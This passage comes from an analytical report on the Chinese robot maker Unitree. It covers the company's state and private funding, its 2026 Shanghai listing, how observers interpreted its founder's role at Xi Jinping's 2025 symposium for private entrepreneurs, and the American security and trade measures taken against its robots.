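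Unitree gives investors a similar warning in its prospectus, citing cooling demand for rented robots, which could lead manufacturers to cut prices, and new competition from Chinese carmakers and electronics companies. Official support for the whole industry therefore has a drawback for Unitree, the industry leader, because it also helps companies that want to take its customers.

### Public money in Unitree

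State-backed investors owned part of Unitree well before Wang met Xi. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry helped to set up, held shares by the start of 2023. It invested another 30 million yuan in January 2024, in a round that raised 600 million. The delivery company Meituan was the largest investor in that round, with 248 million.

Public money was most prominent in the next round, in August 2024, when Unitree raised 285 million yuan at a valuation of about 3.8 billion. The Beijing Robot Industry Development Investment Fund, which the city government backs, invested 150 million yuan, and a fund from Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, added 39 million. Together they supplied two-thirds of the total. This is the clearest case of state support for Unitree, and it came almost six months before the symposium.

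The first funding round after the symposium, in June 2025, relied more on private money. Unitree raised 694 million yuan, including 80 million each from the internet company Tencent and a fund of the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile. The Beijing robot fund and the China Internet Investment Fund invested again, but they and the China Mobile fund supplied only about a fifth of the total. The three earlier state-backed investors held 7.2 per cent of Unitree before the round, and they and the China Mobile fund held 7.5 per cent afterwards.

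Investors now valued Unitree at 12 billion yuan before their new investment, more than three times its valuation the previous August. The symposium may have contributed by making the company look politically safe. But Unitree had also turned profitable, appeared on the Gala and benefited from a worldwide surge of interest in robots, so it is impossible to isolate the symposium's effect. Some of the new investors paid in advance between January and March 2025, the quarter that included both the Gala and the symposium.

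Identifying public investors by fund name alone understates the public share of Unitree. The National Social Security Fund, a state pension reserve, supplied 27 per cent of the money in a fund run by the private venture firm Matrix Partners China. That fund owned 4.3 per cent of Unitree before the listing, which gave the pension reserve an indirect stake of about 1.1 per cent. Special shares with ten votes each gave Wang 69 per cent of the votes, so these public holdings did not amount to state control.

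Direct grants look small beside these investments. Unitree recorded 8.6 million yuan in one-off government grants in the first quarter of 2025, or 3.4 per cent of revenue, and 5.6 million a year later, or 1.3 per cent. In 2024, all one-off items, including grants and investment gains, added 17 million yuan to profit after tax. These figures leave out regular support given under fixed rules, as well as cheap land and research money paid to partners. They are too incomplete to settle the American charge that Unitree depends on generous subsidies, but they show that one-off grants did not rise after the symposium.

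In May 2025, three months after the symposium, Unitree also joined two state-owned city companies in a new Hangzhou centre for testing embodied AI before mass production. Unitree took 10 per cent, and the city companies hold 86 per cent. The centre may give Unitree access to public help, though the 2023 guidance had called for such facilities before the symposium.

Public orders are harder to trace. Unitree sells to universities and research institutes, many of which spend public money, but 44 per cent of the revenue from its main business in 2025 came from abroad. Total revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion in 2025, and humanoid sales rose from 107 million to 868 million. The company links this growth to the worldwide interest in embodied AI that began in early 2025. Unitree itself spent heavily on publicity in early 2026, including promotion around that year's Gala on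 state television.

### The STAR Market listing

The listing brought Unitree far more money than any grant. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang Yandi, 2026) reports that the Shanghai exchange's committee approved the company's application on 1 June 2026, after 73 days. The securities regulator then registered the offer, according to Unitree's notice of 7 August 2026. Official goodwill may have sped up the approval, but Unitree also had a strong application. It was already profitable, unlike the two listed robot makers it used for comparison. It qualified under a general rule for companies with special voting shares, which requires an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan.

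Unitree's issue announcement (2026) priced its shares at 150.80 yuan each. The company sold 10 per cent of its shares, counted after the issue, for 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million), which valued it at 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). The price was 219 times its 2025 earnings, which a large charge for employee shares had reduced. Unitree had planned to spend 4.2 billion yuan of the proceeds, almost half of it on AI models for robots, the weakness Wang talks about most.

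Unitree reserved a fifth of its share offer for selected investors. The published allotment (2026) shows that the pension reserve and investment arms of China's state oil, power grid and telecoms groups bought shares worth 549 million yuan, about 9 per cent of the offer. DeepSeek bought shares worth 141 million yuan and agreed to hold them for three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had sat in the same row as Wang at the symposium.

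Unitree's criteria for selecting investors come closest to a promise of state orders. The company wanted large corporate investors that could use its robots and that, where conditions were equal, were to give priority to testing, adopting or buying its products. Oil companies and grid operators have many remote sites to inspect, so their purchases could become substantial. However, the criteria set no quantities and also applied to private investors.

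Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August 2026 and opened at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the issue price, which briefly valued the company at $66 billion. They rose 460 per cent on the first day, then fell about 19 per cent on the second and 2 per cent on the third, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Chinese regulators tend to keep issue prices low, so large first-day gains are common and are weak evidence of official support for a particular company. After three days the shares still traded at more than four times the issue price, although Unitree's first-quarter profit, excluding one-off items, had fallen by more than half from a year earlier.

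## How observers read Wang's invitation, and what supports each reading

Xinhua's readout did not explain why officials gave Wang one of the six speaking slots, so observers offered their own explanations. Some analysts thought the leadership was ranking industries, while others thought it mainly wanted to reassure private business. Investors looked for shares to buy. American politicians had already begun to treat Unitree as a security risk. Several of these readings can be true at once, but the quality of the evidence for them varies considerably.

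### A ranking of industries

RIETI makes the fullest case that the guest list showed which industries the state favours. Five of the six speakers ran hard tech companies, and the sixth was Liu Yonghao of New Hope. No property developer attended, at a time when that industry was in a deep slump. RIETI takes Wang's presence as a sign that the government will support young entrepreneurs and develop next-generation technologies. Lee (2025) argues in *Xi Jinping's seating plans signal who has Beijing's favor* that every detail, including the seating and the choice of speakers, was a calculated signal. Bloomberg's *Unitree Robots That Dance, Fight Earn Founder Beijing's Acclaim* reports that Wang sat closer to the centre of the front row than Jack Ma or Pony Ma.

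RIETI's count is right, but hard tech is a very broad category. The five companies make phones, cars, chips, telecoms equipment and robots. The count is therefore decent evidence that the leadership prefers manufacturing to property, but much weaker evidence that it prefers robots to anything else. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, whom Baptista and Goh quote, thinks Xi wants private companies to help make China self-reliant in technology and to secure its supply chains. Robots fit those goals, but the goals also explain the presence of New Hope, which makes animal feed, and of the dairy, pig-farming and cybersecurity bosses, whose presence RIETI itself attributes to concern for national security.

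Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the rival Chinese robot maker UBTech, found the meeting very encouraging for "Chinese high-tech companies", according to CGTN's *What's driving China's mind-blowing AI humanoid robotics?* (2025). His comment did not single out robotics companies.

A bigger difficulty is that none of these priorities was new. Tang (2025), in *Will the Stock Rally Sparked by President Xi's Symposium Endure?*, an analysis for Caixin, points out that Xi's report to the 2022 party congress had already stressed security in agriculture, energy and industrial supply chains. The industry ministry had issued its guidance on humanoids 15 months before the symposium. The speaker list may well reflect a real ranking, but anybody could already have found that ranking in published policy. Because robots were an announced priority, an invitation to a robot maker is unsurprising and should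 barely change anyone's view. RIETI also had the benefit of hindsight, because it first published its analysis on 25 March, 20 days after the Government Work Report named embodied AI.

### Restoring confidence

Three days before the meeting, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said Xi wanted to use it to lift the private sector's mood, according to The Hindu's *China's Xi meets with private business leaders in Beijing* (2025). Many analysts agreed afterwards. Jing Qian of the Asia Society called it "a calculated move to restore confidence and rebuild trust" in Bangkok Post's *Beijing's schmoozing of China's private sector a 'strategic move'*. Gordon reports that Larry Hu, chief China economist at the bank Macquarie, told clients Beijing was becoming more pro-business because a second trade war was coming.

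On this reading, Jack Ma was the most important guest, although he did not speak. RIETI thought he attracted the most attention. *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium*, by the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, took his presence as a signal that the government might be moving away from its campaign against the "disorderly expansion of capital". Wang was less important. China Policy thinks Xi hoped to capitalize on two years of good news from private companies, and some of the most recent came from Unitree.

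The official record supports this reading better than the first. Xi spent most of his speech on reassurance, and the first measures that followed applied to private companies in general. On the day of the symposium, leaders of China's legislature proposed reviewing the draft private economy law a week later, according to Geopolitechs. The planning agency soon announced it would revise the negative list and open more national research facilities to private firms.

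It is less clear why a confidence-building exercise needed Wang in particular to speak, since the room was full of successful founders. One possible reason is that the Spring Festival Gala had made him famous. Tens of millions of viewers had just watched Unitree's robots dance, but they may not have known a chip executive. The state broadcaster chose to put the robots on the programme, however, so official interest in robots could explain both the broadcast and the invitation.

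Wang's invitation may also reflect Hangzhou's new reputation. RIETI describes the city as an emerging hub of private high-tech companies that was attracting particular attention. This helps to explain why Wang attended, but not why he spoke when Liang Wenfeng and Jack Ma, whose companies also come from Hangzhou, did not.

Wang's age seems to explain his invitation better than a government priority on robots does. Xi's one known reply to him was about younger generations. Organizers who wanted a speaker to represent young founders had few guests to choose from, and Wang was the youngest and had just been on television. This reading is still a guess about their motives, but unlike the robot explanation, it has some support from Xi's own words.

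### A cue for investors

Shirley Wong, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that Unitree's appearance at the meeting could increase interest in Chinese robotics start-ups, which she thought might become the biggest source of growth in Chinese stock market listings over the next couple of years. She also gave reasons unrelated to Xi, including advances in AI, population trends and industry's demand for efficiency. Unitree's listing 18 months later fits her forecast, though one listing is not enough to show that robotics led the market.

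Investors could not buy Unitree shares in February 2025, so they bought shares in its suppliers. On 21 February the South China Morning Post reported that shares in Zhejiang Changsheng Sliding Bearings had risen 62 per cent in five trading days. Shares in Ningbo Shuanglin Auto Parts were up 575 per cent from a year earlier.

Changsheng's share price had already more than quadrupled before its five-day rise of 62 per cent, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the symposium. The gain over 12 months, including those five days, was more than 600 per cent. A share that cost 100 yuan at the start of that period would have cost about 430 yuan before the five-day rise and at least 700 yuan after it.

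Other news was also pushing prices up. DeepSeek's success had made investors keen on Chinese technology, and the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong, had gained 28 per cent since New Year. Alibaba was up more than 55 per cent. The gala had made robots fashionable. Reuters had also reported the planned symposium the Friday before it took place, so some investors may have bought before Xi spoke. A proper test would compare the share prices of robot suppliers with those of similar manufacturers in the hours after the guest list became public. Neither Bloomberg nor the South China Morning Post makes this comparison, and newspapers tend to pick the shares that rose most as examples.

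The fall in Baidu's shares is better evidence that people traded on the guest list, because the market was rising at the time. But share prices reflect only what investors believed about the state's intentions, and investors had no more access to Xi's reasoning than the commentators who studied the seating charts.

### The American security case

American concern about Unitree predates the symposium. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* column, Senator Katie Britt and Jacob Helberg, then a member of a congressional commission on China, named the company and urged Washington to act quickly against the threat of Chinese robots. They argued that American troops would face "fatal disadvantages" if the United States fell further behind. In May 2024, Chinese state media released videos of Unitree's robot dogs carrying assault rifles in an exercise by the Chinese and Cambodian armies.

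Unitree told Bloomberg that it makes its products for civilian use and does not take part in military uses of them. It also pointed to a 2022 statement in which it, Boston Dynamics and other companies promised not to weaponize their robots. This reply covers Unitree's own conduct, but a customer could still attach a gun. The videos show that an army had the robots but not how it got them. The Wire China (2026) found that American universities, police departments and the US military have also regularly bought Unitree's machines.

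The security flaws that researchers have found in Unitree's robots are harder to dismiss. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes two. A back door in the Go1 robot dog connected it to a cloud service in China, and affected robots later turned up on the networks of MIT, Princeton and other universities. The other flaw let an attacker take full control of several newer models over Bluetooth, and the attack could spread from one robot to others nearby. These flaws are dangerous whether or not Unitree left them in on purpose, and regardless of who funded its growth, but they don't show that Beijing directs the company.

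John Moolenaar's accusation about subsidies has less evidence behind it. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026), he said state money let Unitree flood the market with "artificially cheap products", but gave no figure for the subsidies. The price gap is large. Bloomberg put Unitree's Go2 robot dog at $2,800 and a similar Boston Dynamics machine at about $74,500. The one-off grants in Unitree's filings are far too small to explain that difference, though support not listed in the filings might explain more of it. The announcement also included an endorsement from the head of Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker that would benefit from a ban on Chinese competitors.

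Moolenaar made the accusation while introducing the Guard Act on 3 June 2026. The bill would give national security agencies a year to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other adversary countries. Robots that failed the review would go on the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Robots not reviewed within the year would go on the list automatically.

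The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 22 July, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *GUARD Act of 2026*, lists it as still in committee. On the day of the hearing, the full House passed an annual defence bill. According to the House Select Committee on China, that bill includes the Guard Act's requirement that the Pentagon start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. The defence bill would also stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating Chinese humanoids, but it omits the Guard Act's most sweeping measures, the South China Morning Post reports. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's text with one from a Senate committee in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

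| Date (2026) | American measure | Effect on Unitree | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Guard Act | Could keep its robots out of the US market | In committee |
| 8 June | Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Names it, but lets it keep operating in the US | In force |
| 22 July | Annual defence bill | Would end Pentagon purchases of its humanoids | House and a Senate committee have passed versions |
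| 28 July | FCC Covered List | Blocks new models, leaves authorized ones on sale | In force |

The FCC (2026) has done much of what Moolenaar wanted. Since 28 July, new models of humanoids and robot dogs from any foreign country generally cannot get authorization unless the Pentagon approves them. The FCC acted on a finding by agencies that the White House had convened. The agencies cited supply chains and hacking, not subsidies, and the FCC notice defines the robots by place of manufacture rather than by company. In practice China is the target. Reuters' sources expect exemptions for many suppliers outside China, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times. China's commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and demanded that Washington withdraw them.

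Unitree warned investors that it might be unable to sell its next generation of robots in the United States, which supplied 13.3 per cent of its revenue in its latest reported period. Its main current models already have authorization. Moolenaar said in a statement from the House Select Committee on China that he still wants Congress to pass the Guard Act because a later administration could easily reverse the FCC's policy.

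This case hardly relies on the symposium. Moolenaar's announcement does not mention it, and the Pentagon's choice of companies does not match Xi's guest list. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) reports that the department added Unitree to its list in June along with BYD and Alibaba, but also Baidu, whose chief executive did not attend the symposium.

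### Do speaking slots predict policy?

The speaking slots probably did not show how the state ranked industries in February 2025. Wang spoke and Liang did not, which would place robots above AI models. That is hard to believe three weeks after DeepSeek had shaken American markets, and harder still given Wang's own view that AI is what robots lack. Analysts did not interpret Liang's silence that way. RIETI took his attendance alone as proof that AI was a core part of national strategy, a stronger conclusion than it drew from Wang's speech. It found a signal in both cases, so it wasn't really using the speaking slots as evidence. Of the six guests it singled out as noteworthy, three did not speak, and it passed over three who did.

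Xi's handshakes do not distinguish Wang from Liang either. Bloomberg reports that Xi shook Wang's hand. Sinocism, a newsletter by the China analyst Bill Bishop, reports that CCTV showed Xi shaking Liang's hand too.

The work report that followed in March allows a rough check. It listed four industries of the future: embodied AI, 6G, biomanufacturing and quantum technology. Wang's company works on the first and Huawei on the second, but no speaker at the symposium represented the other two. One speaker represented animal feed, which was not on the list. Two matches out of four are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since officials had begun drafting the report before the meeting.

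Earlier symposiums give less reason for optimism. Xi's November 2018 reassurances came two years before the regulatory campaign, and his July 2020 meeting came only about four months before officials stopped Ant Group's listing. Investors who relied on either meeting as a forecast for the internet industry would have lost money.

Several China specialists doubted in February 2025 that the new meeting would change much. Pettis (2025), an economist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that without more government spending to raise demand, such meetings were "unlikely to cause much more than a surge in hopeful articles". Bishop was still waiting for substantive policy. *Xi Jinping's Meeting with Private Tech Entrepreneurs*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, found that Xi's demands matched the same national goals that had led to the crackdown on technology companies. These doubts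 about whether policy had changed don't address Lee's narrower claim that the seating showed whom Beijing favoured that day.

Lee's claim would be easier to judge if someone had checked the seating and speakers at the 2018 and 2020 meetings against how the guests' industries later fared. Tang notes that many market analysts compared the 2025 guests with those of 2018. That comparison shows how official favour shifted between the two meetings, but not whether the companies favoured in 2018 benefited from it.
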